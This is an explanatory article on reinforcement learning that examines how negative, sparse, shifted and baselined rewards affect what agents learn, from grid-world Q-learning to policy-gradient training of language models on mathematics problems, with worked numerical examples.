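# Negative and sparse rewards in training AI agents

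## What a reward does to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards that grade what happened, but it is not shown the right move. After each try, an algorithm adjusts the agent slightly so that its total reward tends to rise over many tries. Engineers have used the method to train programs to play video games, steer robots and, in recent years, solve mathematical problems and write code.

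A designer can give an agent positive rewards for success, negative rewards for failure, or both, and can make rewards so rare that most attempts earn nothing. The question here is whether agents that learn mainly from positive rewards, or from rare ones, learn less well than others or behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Intuitions from raising children or training dogs are a poor guide, for reasons that lie in the arithmetic of the update rules.

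### A game player and a language model

In a simple computer game, a character starts on one square of a grid and has to reach an exit on another, but can fall into a pit beside the shortest route. The **state** is the current situation, here the square where the character stands. The **actions** are the four moves. The designer sets the rewards at +1 for reaching the exit, −1 for falling into the pit, and 0 for every other move. The **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In most modern systems it is a neural network that gives each action a probability. An **attempt** is one try, from the start square to the exit or the pit (also called a rollout, trajectory, episode or response in papers).

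The total reward of an attempt is its **return**. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, reaching the exit is worth 1 on the agent's next move, 0.9 on the second move, and 0.81 on the third. Discounting therefore gives quick escapes a higher return than slow ones, whereas without it both have the same return in this game. A **value function** gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The square next to the exit can have a high value even though the agent gets no reward for standing on it.

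The other agent is a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training such models, uses the same terms with a few changes. The prompt is the state, and the model's whole answer counts as one action, which earns a single reward, usually with no discounting. Unlike the game player, which begins with random moves, the language model starts this training having already learned a great deal from text.

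For mathematics, a small program can assign the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models made eight attempts at each problem, and the program gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Much of the recent evidence comes from similar set-ups.

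### Learning what each action is worth

Value-based learners estimate how good each action is and then mostly take the best one. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. When a move leads to a new state s′ and pays a reward r, the rule is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

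Here α is the step size, and "max" takes the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the new state. The reward just received plus the discounted maximum gives a new estimate, and the bracket is the difference between this and the old estimate. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new one.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the character steps onto the exit, the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the character moves onto the square before the exit, that move earns no reward, but the best estimate from that square is now 0.5, so the estimate for the move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The value of the exit spreads backwards through the grid, square by square. Until the agent first reaches the exit, it has no positive value to spread.

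Falling into the pit lowers the estimate for that one move to −0.5, but the same square offers other moves whose estimates are still 0. The update for an earlier square uses only the highest of these estimates. As long as there is a way around the pit, the penalty therefore doesn't spread back along the route as a success does.

Real games have far too many states for a table of values, so DeepMind's Deep Q-Networks use a neural network to estimate the values instead. Lambert recounts that these networks learned popular video games from scratch.

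### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient learners skip the estimates of worth and change the probabilities of actions themselves. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule on which most later ones build, under the name REINFORCE. In modern notation:

change in parameters = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

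The last factor is the direction in which the network's parameters must move to make the chosen action more probable (strictly, to raise the logarithm of its probability). G is the return, and b is a baseline, a reference level that designers subtract from the return. When b is 0, the return multiplies the step directly. A return of +1 then makes the action more likely, −1 makes it less likely, and 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. The name is an acronym for the three factors in the formula, though Lambert suspects that the word came before the expansion.

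An attempt usually contains many actions and only one reward at the end, so Williams adds up the directions for all the steps and multiplies the sum by that reward. This is crude, because if a language model reasons correctly for twenty lines and makes a mistake in the final one, the −1 applies to every token, including those in the twenty good lines. Averaging over many attempts compensates, since good lines also appear in successful attempts, where the update makes them more likely. Williams proved that with a single step size the average update follows the gradient of expected reward exactly, though any one update can still be badly wrong.

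### Where the probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so an agent can't make one action likelier without making others less likely. In most networks a function called softmax takes care of this. The network gives each action a a score H(a), and the probability of the action is

π(a) = e^H(a) / (sum of e^H(b) over all actions b)

Differentiating the logarithm gives a simple rule. When REINFORCE updates on a chosen action, that action's score changes in proportion to 1 − π(a), and the score of every other action b changes the opposite way, in proportion to π(b). Take three actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, treat the scores as the parameters, and make one update with a step size of 1:

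| Update | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from start (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0 |
| Agent chose A, return +1 | 68.1% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 1.22 | 0.10 |
| Agent chose A, return −1 | 31.8% | 42.5% | 25.6% | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| Agent chose C, return −1 | 62.5% | 30.7% | 6.8% | 1.21 | 0.11 |

The penalty on A raises the probabilities of both B and C, whether or not they are good actions, and B gains more because its probability was higher to begin with. The same arithmetic applies at every token in a language model, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens in place of three actions. The model computes its probabilities from parameters that many problems share, so an update on one problem also shifts the probabilities on others.

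**Entropy**, calculated as −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a) over the actions, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and, with three actions, reaches its maximum of 1.58 when they are equally likely. A penalty can raise or lower entropy, depending on which action is penalised. In the table, penalising the most likely action, A, raised it, but penalising the least likely, C, lowered it about as much as rewarding A did.

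**KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence** measures how far one distribution has moved from another: Σ π_new(a) log₂ [π_new(a) / π_old(a)]. The reward for A and the penalty on A moved the policy equally far, about 0.10 bits, but in different directions. Lambert describes the standard way to limit this movement, which is to train the model to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original language model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Many recent projects that train models on reasoning problems have dropped this penalty.

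### Whose attempts the agent learns from

The guarantee behind REINFORCE holds for attempts the current policy made. Learning from those is **on-policy**. Learning from attempts by an older or different policy is **off-policy**, and Q-learning can do it because the max in its formula refers to the best next action, not the one the agent took. Language-model training is mostly close to on-policy. According to Lambert, training commonly takes one to four update steps on a batch of attempts before collecting new ones, with a correction for the small mismatch.

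In a standard textbook exercise, two learning methods respond differently to the same penalties. The exercise is a version of the grid game with a cliff along the shortest route. Every move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the character back to the start. The agent makes a random move 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning settles on the route right along the edge, which is best for an agent that never moves at random, so its random moves keep taking it off the cliff. An on-policy relative called Sarsa replaces the max with the value of the action the agent takes next, including random moves. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

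### Eight attempts at one problem

Later sections reuse this example. A language model attempts one mathematics problem eight times. The checker accepts two attempts, the **successes**, and rejects six, the **failures**. The **solve rate**, written p, is the share of the policy's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the estimate here is 2/8 = 0.25. This estimate is rough, because a policy with a true solve rate of 0.1 would still produce two or more successes in about 19% of batches of eight.

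A solve rate describes one try. Often it matters more whether the agent can find the answer at all, given several tries, and for that researchers use **pass@k**: the share of problems that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Zhu and colleagues estimate it by drawing more attempts than k and calculating how often a random selection of k would include a success, since with only k attempts per problem the figure would jump around too much. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for one problem is

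pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. In the example, n = 8 and c = 2. For k = 1 this gives 0.25, the solve rate again. There are 28 ways to pick two attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 13/28, or about 0.46. For k = 4 it is 1 − 15/70, about 0.79, and for k = 7 it is 1, since there are only six failures to draw.

Averaged over many problems, pass@k can rank two agents differently depending on k. If one agent always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 0.5. If another solves every problem with a probability of 0.3, its pass@1 is 0.3, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. The first agent is better for someone who needs a dependable single answer, while someone who can easily check answers and try again is better off with the second. The second is probably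 also better for further training, because it still produces successes to learn from on every problem.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is **sparse** if it is the same for almost all steps or attempts and differs only at rare events, such as reaching the goal. The common value need not be zero. A maze that gives a reward of -1 for every move until the exit is as sparse as one that gives 0, because in both mazes good and bad moves receive the same reward. A **dense** reward varies along the way. Lambert's example is a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, so feedback follows soon after it switches the heater on or off.

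A reward can be sparse within an attempt or across attempts. The language model in the running example gets one number for an attempt that may be hundreds of tokens long, which makes it hard to work out which step deserved the credit. Its successes are common enough that the reward is not sparse across attempts. On a problem with a solve rate of one in a thousand, though, about 99% of batches of eight attempts would contain no success, and therefore no credit to assign.

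### Negative rewards, negative advantages and negative reinforcement

Discussions of "negative" training signals conflate at least four things. One is a **negative reward**, which is a reward that the designer set below zero. Under Zhu and colleagues' scoring, each of the six failures in the running example receives −1.

A **negative advantage** means that an outcome was worse than the baseline. The update makes an action less likely when its advantage is negative, whether or not its reward is. Suppose the checker gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and two of the eight attempts succeed. If the designer uses the average reward, 0.25, as the baseline, every failure has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely, although no reward was negative. An action can also become more likely when every reward is negative. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 per move and usually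 needs twenty moves to escape. If it escapes in fifteen, its return is −15 against a baseline of −20, so its advantage is +5 and the update makes its moves more likely.

A **missing reward** is usually a zero, and its effect depends on the algorithm. Williams points out that, for a single choice between two actions, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline is the same as an older scheme called reward-inaction, in which a success strengthens the action and a failure changes nothing. He compares it with reward-penalty, which adds a term that makes the other action more likely after a failure. In Q-learning, a zero can lower an estimate without such a term. If the agent's estimate for a move is 0.5 and the move ends the attempt with no reward, the estimate drops to 0.25 (with α = 0.5).

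**Negative reinforcement** is a psychology term that does not mean negative reward. The entry *reinforcement* in IUPAC's glossary of neurotoxicology defines it as removing or withholding an adverse stimulus so that a behaviour becomes more likely. Using a stimulus to make a behaviour less likely is punishment. A car that buzzes until the driver fastens the seat belt uses negative reinforcement, and in the terms used here, fastening the belt is an action with a positive advantage. According to the university page *negative reinforcement (Avoidance conditioning)*, most classroom teachers misunderstand the term, and many take it to mean harsh punishment. Machine-learning papers have added to the confusion. In the title of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, "negative reinforcement" refers to updates that lower the probability of wrong answers, which a psychologist would call punishment.

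### Why praise and punishment mislead

Reinforcement learning borrowed from earlier research on how animals learn. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by clawing at a string or pushing a bar, and saw their escape times fall from minutes to seconds. He thought that the pleasure of getting out stamped in the moves that had worked. Given this history, it is natural to expect that an agent that receives mostly penalties will become timid, or that one that receives only rewards will never learn what to avoid.

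In the update rules, a reward of −1 is a multiplier. It does not identify which of five hundred tokens was wrong, and softmax moves the freed probability to whatever was already likely. A child whose father shouts at her for running into the road knows which act he means and can work out what to do instead. She may also become afraid of him, or check next time that he isn't looking. The update rules contain nothing like this. Praise and punishment feel like different kinds of thing to a person, but for the agent they are points on one scale, and the effect of each depends on what the designer compares it with. A pupil who never succeeds may stop trying, whereas a REINFORCE agent with no baseline that earns 0 on ten thousand attempts in a row ends with exactly the policy it started with.

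Agents that learn mostly from penalties may still turn out differently from agents that learn mostly from rewards. Any such difference has to be explained by which probabilities changed and what the agent then tried as a result.

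## Choosing the zero point: goal rewards, step penalties and constant offsets

A designer who wants an agent to reach an exit quickly can give it a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that, or a reward of −1 for every move and 0 on arrival. The same route to the exit is usually best under both schemes, but they set the zero point differently. That difference can determine whether the agent heads for the exit at all and how long it takes to find it the first time.

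### When a constant changes the best policy

Some tasks never end. A program that manages a warehouse's stock, for example, gets a reward every day for as long as it runs. Adding a constant c to every reward in such a **continuing task** raises every policy's return by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, every policy gains 20, so the best policy stays the same.

In an **episodic task**, where attempts end, the agent collects the constant once per step until it stops. A positive constant therefore favours long attempts and a negative one favours short attempts. Suppose that a grid game gives −1 for every move. The exit is ten moves away and pays nothing extra, and a pit one move away costs an extra 5. Without discounting, the returns are:

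| Reward per move | Walk to the exit | Jump into the pit | Wander for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −6 | falls without limit |
| 0 (after adding 1) | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| +1 (after adding 2) | +10 | −4 | grows without limit |

With −1 per move, the best policy is to jump into the pit, because one move plus the pit's extra −5 totals −6, while the ten-move walk to the exit totals −10. With +1 per move, the best policy is to wander forever, even with discounting. At γ = 0.9, wandering forever returns 10 and walking to the exit returns 6.5. With 0 per move, the agent avoids the pit but has no reason to go to the exit.

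These effects arise because being finished in an episodic task has an implicit reward of 0. An attempt that has ended is mathematically the same as one that continues forever in a final state with a reward of 0 per step, which researchers call an absorbing state. If the designer adds 2 to every move but leaves the absorbing state at 0, being finished becomes worse relative to continuing. Adding 2 there as well would restore the original ranking. At γ = 0.9, the pit would then return 14, the exit 13.5 and wandering 10, so the agent would jump into the pit again.

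The designer can repair the first version by setting the extra penalty for the pit above 9 or the reward at the exit above 4. For the last version, *Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives the general condition that the reward for entering the goal must exceed r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward for an ordinary move. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exit reward must be more than 10.

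Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy for a language model that gets one reward for a whole answer. For example, scoring answers +2 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 raises every return by 1. The shift can still change how learning proceeds if the algorithm doesn't subtract a baseline. A constant reward for every token could change the best policy, because the total would depend on the answer's length and the model decides when to stop writing.

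### Finding the goal for the first time

Two reward schemes can have the same best policy, yet an agent may find it much faster under one of them. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) compared a goal reward (1 on arrival, 0 otherwise, with discounting) with a step penalty (−1 per move). Earlier work had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could need exponentially many moves to find a goal unless researchers added special exploration methods. Koenig and Simmons proved that changing the rewards or the initial estimates is enough to avoid this problem.

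*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) gives bounds on the average number of moves before the agent first reaches the goal, when all estimates start at zero. With n states, this number can be at least exponential in n under the goal reward, but it is at most proportional to n³ under the step penalty. The proofs assume that every action has a fixed outcome, that the agent can reach the goal from every state, and that there are at most n² actions in total. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the step size α is 1.

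Koenig's example of the exponential case is a corridor of n squares with the goal at the far end. On every square after the first, the agent can step forward or go straight back to the start. Under the goal reward, all values stay at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal. The agent has no record of which actions it has tried, so it can do no better than choose at random, and to reach the goal it has to pick "forward" n − 2 times in a row. By Koenig's formula, this takes 3 · 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 moves on average, which is 46 for six squares, 766 for ten and 786,430 for twenty.

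Under the step penalty the estimates change from the first move. Here are the first eight moves with γ = 1, assuming that every tie goes the wrong way:

| Move | Square | Estimate for "forward" | Estimate for "back" | Choice | New estimate for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | forward | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | back | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | – | forward | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | forward | −1 |
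| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | back | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | – | forward | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | −2 | forward | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | −2 | forward | −1 |

On move 2 the agent goes back to the start. The move carries a penalty of 1 and the best estimate at the start is −1, so the estimate for "back" drops to −2. When the agent returns to square 2, it chooses "forward", which still has its initial estimate of 0. No action's true value is as high as 0, because every action carries a penalty of at least 1. An untried action therefore has a higher estimate than any the agent has tried, so the agent works through the untried ones.

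Koenig and Simmons demonstrate this with a six-square corridor in *Exploration with and without a Map*. The agent reaches the goal in 21 moves even when all ties go against it, while random choice takes 46 on average. With ten squares, the same procedure takes 67 moves, while random choice averages 766.

The penalty works by making the initial estimates too high. A designer can get the same effect without a penalty by setting high initial estimates directly, which researchers call **optimistic initialisation**. Koenig shows that an agent with the goal reward and initial estimates of 1 also stays within the n³ bound. The estimate for the first action it tries drops from 1 to γ, say 0.9, while the estimates for untried actions stay at 1.

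The exponential gap arises only in environments where mistakes take many moves to undo. In an ordinary grid, where the agent can reverse every move, the average number of moves random wandering needs to find the goal grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states. Koenig warned that grids and sliding-tile puzzles, the usual tests, therefore hide the difference between good and bad methods. He also said he knew of no real-world task resembling his corridor, though a video game that sends the player back to the first level after each mistake comes close. A step penalty does not make every search short, either. In some state spaces, any method that starts without knowledge can need n³/6 − n/6 moves, or 1,330 for twenty states.

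### Initial values and shifted rewards

The corridor is one case of a more general rule. Matignon and colleagues compare the initial estimate with r/(1 − γ), the return from collecting the ordinary step reward r forever. If the initial estimate is higher, trying an action lowers that action's estimate, so the agent explores systematically. If it is lower, trying an action raises its estimate, so the agent keeps returning to places it already knows, which they call "moving round in circles". If the two are equal, the agent starts with a random walk.

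If an agent's value estimates start at 0, the sign of the step reward determines whether the first try of an action raises or lowers its estimate. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimate falls to −0.1 if the step reward is −1, stays at 0 if the reward is 0, and rises to +0.1 if the reward is +1.

Matignon and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated mouse in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, where moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. With optimistic estimates, the mouse reached the cheese faster in the first trials, but after some trials it was still exploring and took more steps than it needed to. Mice with estimates below the threshold took so long that the researchers left them out of the results.

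In deep Q-learning the designer can't set the starting estimates by filling in a table, and a new network usually gives estimates close to 0. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, showed that shifting the rewards has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. Adding b to every reward moves the true values by b/(1 − γ), so a network that starts near 0 is equivalent to one that learns from the original rewards but starts near −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from every reward is equivalent to starting all estimates at +10.

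In a maze with a reward of +1 in the far corner and nothing elsewhere, a negative shift helped Q-learning find the goal sooner, and worked better than either occasional random moves or a bonus for rarely visited states. The bonus arrives only after the agent has tried something new, whereas the shift makes its estimates of untried actions optimistic from the start. Sun and colleagues also improved random network distillation, a curiosity method that gives a bonus in unfamiliar situations, by shifting its rewards downwards. That bonus is never negative, so without the shift it partly discourages exploration.

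Sun and colleagues say that shifting the rewards by a constant does not change the best policy, but their formula assumes that the agent receives the constant at every step forever. In a maze that ends only at the goal, a negative shift is a step penalty and does no harm. In the game with the pit, the same shift could make jumping into the pit the best choice. A designer who wants optimism in a task with bad endings has to check first that the shift won't make the agent prefer them, or raise the initial estimates instead.

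### Traps that do not end the attempt

The pit attracts the agent because falling in ends the step penalties. A robot that falls down a staircase may instead lie there and keep receiving −1 per step, without ever reaching its goal. Koenig and Liu (2002) studied such traps in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* and showed that with a step penalty and no discounting, the plan with the highest expected reward always reaches the goal if any plan can. With discounting, neither the step penalty nor the goal reward guarantees this.

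This happens because discounting limits the total penalty for getting stuck. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step for ever adds up to only 10. Suppose a safe route takes twenty moves, and a short cut takes two but carries a 50% risk of falling on the first move and being stuck for ever. The safe route returns −8.8. The short cut returns half of −10 plus half of −1.9, or about −6.0, so the agent takes the short cut. Under the goal reward, the short cut returns 0.45 and the safe route 0.14, so the agent makes the same choice. Without discounting, any chance of being stuck for ever makes the expected total penalty infinite, so the agent takes the safe route. Koenig and Liu interpret discounting as a model of an agent that is optimistic in the face of uncertainty and ranks plans as a risk-seeking gambler would.

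A γ closer to 1 raises the limit on the total step penalty. At γ = 0.99, getting stuck gives a return of −100, the short cut about −51 and the safe route −18.2. But high discount factors cause other problems when rewards have an offset.

### Removing the offset in continuing tasks

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, but it can make that policy much harder to learn. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Reward Centering* with three states, A, B and C, that follow one another in a loop. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other moves give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The differences between states stay close to 1 or 2, but a network must also learn a common level of about 100, and small errors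 in that level can obscure the differences that matter for choosing actions.

The common level is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Their remedy is to estimate the average reward and subtract it from each reward before the update. The simplest estimate is a running average R̄, updated after every reward R:

R̄ ← R̄ + β (R − R̄)

Here β is a small step size. With the average removed, the values at γ = 0.99 become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Adding a constant to all the rewards then has no lasting effect, because the average changes by the same amount. The running average measures the rewards of the policy that is acting, so it can be wrong for an off-policy learner, which evaluates a different policy. For off-policy learning, Naik and colleagues replace R − R̄ in the update of R̄ with the error in the value estimate, which is the bracket in the Q-learning rule with R̄ subtracted from the reward.

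*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centering on a larger scale, with five common algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. Without centering, all five did poorly when the rewards shared a large offset or the discount factor was high. Centering with the value error improved each algorithm on many tasks, did no harm on the others, and removed the sensitivity to offsets. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering. In the smaller tests by Naik and colleagues, a high γ had only affected the speed of learning.

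The same experiments show that the penalty for ending an attempt strongly affects what an agent learns. Wan and colleagues took walking-robot tasks that normally end when the robot falls and made them continuing tasks. Each fall carried a penalty of 10 and returned the robot to its start, and later rewards still counted. The agents learned policies that fell more often but earned more total reward than policies from the ordinary episodic version. Raising the penalty reduced the number of falls and in some cases increased the total reward. An episodic agent loses all future reward when it falls, so it learns to give up almost any other reward to avoid falling, which may be more than the designer intended.

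Subtracting the average reward is safe only because a continuing task has no ending. In the game with the exit and the pit, subtracting the average would change the problem by shifting the reward for playing relative to the reward for having finished.

### Imitation learners that loiter or quit

The zero point matters even when nobody chooses the rewards by hand, as in imitation learning. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both increase with D, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

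*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the always-positive and always-negative versions of the reward have different effects. The first rewards the agent for continuing the episode, and the second penalizes every step. In the paper's example of the always-positive version, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The reward from the trained discriminator is about 0.30 for the first move, about 0.48 for the second, and about 0 for a move back from 2 to 1, which the expert never makes. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77. An agent that goes to state 2, back to 1, and then through 2 to the goal returns 1.06, more than the expert, because it collects the 0.30 twice.

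The sign of the reward can by itself lead an agent to useful behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by replacing the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so that every action earned the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that directly copied the expert's actions. A constant reward for surviving suits Hopper because the task gives a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. But the always-positive reward failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

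A reward that can take either sign can still lead agents to end attempts early. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the expert. This reward is negative whenever D is below 0.5. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behavior from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learned to end the attempt instead of imitating the expert.

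Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by making the reward for the absorbing state explicit. They added this state to the recordings of both expert and agent, and the discriminator learned a reward for it as for any other state. The absorbing state then earns a high reward if the expert finishes quickly and a low one if the expert stays upright as long as possible. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm task from the same kind of noisy human demonstrations.

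### Offline agents that ignored the wrong rewards

The learning algorithm can also create a bonus for survival. In **offline reinforcement learning**, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained such agents on recordings of Hopper after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Many of these agents moved forward well and stayed upright for longer than the policy that produced the recordings. Some even outperformed agents trained on the true rewards. Similar results appeared with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

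The explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic, treating anything outside the recordings as bad because the agent can't check it. The recordings are also usually biased in a helpful way, because people stop recording when something goes wrong.

Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings that touched the lava stopped at once, while an agent that reached the key could stay there until the end. In a simplified version with ten-step attempts, suppose the learner counts every missing step as −1. If all rewards are zero, a recording that reaches the key and lasts the full ten steps is worth 0, and one that ends in lava after three steps is worth −7. If the true rewards are inverted, so that touching the lava gives +1 once and touching the key gives −1 once, the totals become −1 for the key and −6 for the lava,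 so the key still scores higher. In the original grid, an agent that only copied the recorded actions failed because it imitated the bad recordings along with the good ones.

The pessimism acts like a low zero point. Almost any reward in the recordings is better than what the learner assumes about the unknown, so the agent tries to stay where it has data. Adding a positive constant to the rewards has a similar effect, because it leaves the estimates for unseen actions too low. Sun and colleagues used this method to improve existing offline algorithms.

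This robustness depends on the recordings. If people had kept the failures running and cut the successes short, the same pessimism would favour failure, and the agent might fail even with correct rewards. Li and colleagues point out that more varied recordings make agents more sensitive to wrong rewards, because there are more ways to stay within the data. They recommend that anyone testing an offline algorithm also train it on wrong rewards. If the agent does just as well, its score is little evidence that it learned from the rewards.

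## Choosing a baseline

A policy-gradient update subtracts a baseline from each return. If the return is below the baseline, the update makes the action less likely, so an agent can learn to avoid some actions even when every reward is positive.

### Contrast from rewards that are all positive

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that pay 10 and 9. It starts with a probability of 50% for each, and the step size is 1. This table shows how one update changes the first action's softmax score:

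| Baseline | Agent draws the first action | Agent draws the second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4.5 | +0.25 |
| 9.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 12 | −1 | +1.5 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, whichever action the agent draws becomes more likely. The agent learns to favor the better action only because that action's updates are slightly larger. Each update differs from the average update by 4.75, which is nineteen times the average. Reducing the typical error to 0.25 would require averaging 361 draws. With a baseline of 9.5, every draw gives exactly the right update. Rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 without a baseline would produce the same updates, so negative rewards have no advantage over a baseline here.

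### Why the average update stays the same

The baseline adds −b ∇ log π(a | s) to the update for action a. Averaged over the actions that the policy itself chooses, and leaving out the minus sign, this comes to:

Σ π(a | s) b ∇ log π(a | s) = b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π and takes b out of the sum, because b is the same for every action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

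The proof holds only if b does not depend on the chosen action. If the designer subtracted 10 from the first action's reward and 9 from the second's, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. The actions must also come from the current policy, so the cancellation can fail with off-policy data.

The baseline may still differ from state to state, so for a language model it can depend on the problem and all the tokens so far. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that it can't use later tokens or the checker's verdict on the same attempt, since both can depend on the token whose probability is being adjusted.

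The baseline does change the variance of the updates, which is a quadratic function of b with its minimum at

b* = E[G ‖∇ log π‖²] / E[‖∇ log π‖²]

This is an average of the returns G in which attempts with larger gradients count for more, so it usually differs from the mean return. If the agent in the example already picks the first action 90% of the time, the mean return is 9.9 but b* is 9.1, because the rare draws of the second action cause the largest steps. Most designers use the mean return because it is easier to estimate and usually close enough.

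Noise can ruin a long training run. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe language models that improve for hundreds of steps until the gradient suddenly surges and their scores collapse. Longer answers make this worse because each token adds noise and the same final reward multiplies all of it. To reduce the noise, they approximate the variance-minimising baseline separately at each token, using only probabilities the model has already computed. With four attempts per problem, this method matched the performance of ordinary training with 32.

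### Constants, running averages and critics

The simplest baseline is a constant, such as 0.5 when the checker gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A constant doesn't adjust for how hard each problem is. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.9, a baseline of 0.5 gives routine successes an advantage of +0.5 and rare failures −0.5. A baseline of 0.9 would give successes +0.1 and failures −0.9.

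A running average adapts as the agent improves. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep one for each problem as a weighted count of successes and failures. If a problem has two successes and six failures, the baseline is 0.25, and a new success has an advantage of 0.75. The old counts then shrink, say by 10%, and the new success is added, which raises the baseline to 2.8/8.2, or 0.34. The counts shrink faster when the policy has changed more. The baseline has to be the value from before the attempt, or it would depend on the action.

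Xu and Ding's method uses a running average as the baseline, while the more common method uses the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Xu and Ding's method scored 3.4 percentage points higher on five hard mathematics benchmarks. They also changed how training scales advantages and selects problems, so the running average may not account for the whole gain.

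A **critic** is a second network that learns the value function, so it can give a different baseline at every token. Suppose a failed attempt consists of a good first half, a line with a mistake, and the rest. The critic estimates the chance of success as 0.25 at the start, 0.8 after the good half and 0.05 after the mistake. Subtracting these estimates from the final reward of 0 gives the three parts advantages of −0.25, −0.8 and −0.05. The mistake gets the largest penalty, but the good half is also penalized.

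Alternatively, the designer can compare each estimate with the next one. The advantages are then +0.55, −0.75 and −0.05, so the good half becomes more likely even though the attempt failed. This works only if the critic is accurate. Generalised advantage estimation, a common method, blends the two calculations with a setting λ, where 1 means using only the final reward and 0 only the next estimate. With λ = 1, a poor critic makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct. With a lower λ, the critic's errors can bias the updates, and Venkatraman and colleagues advise against a lower λ for language models.

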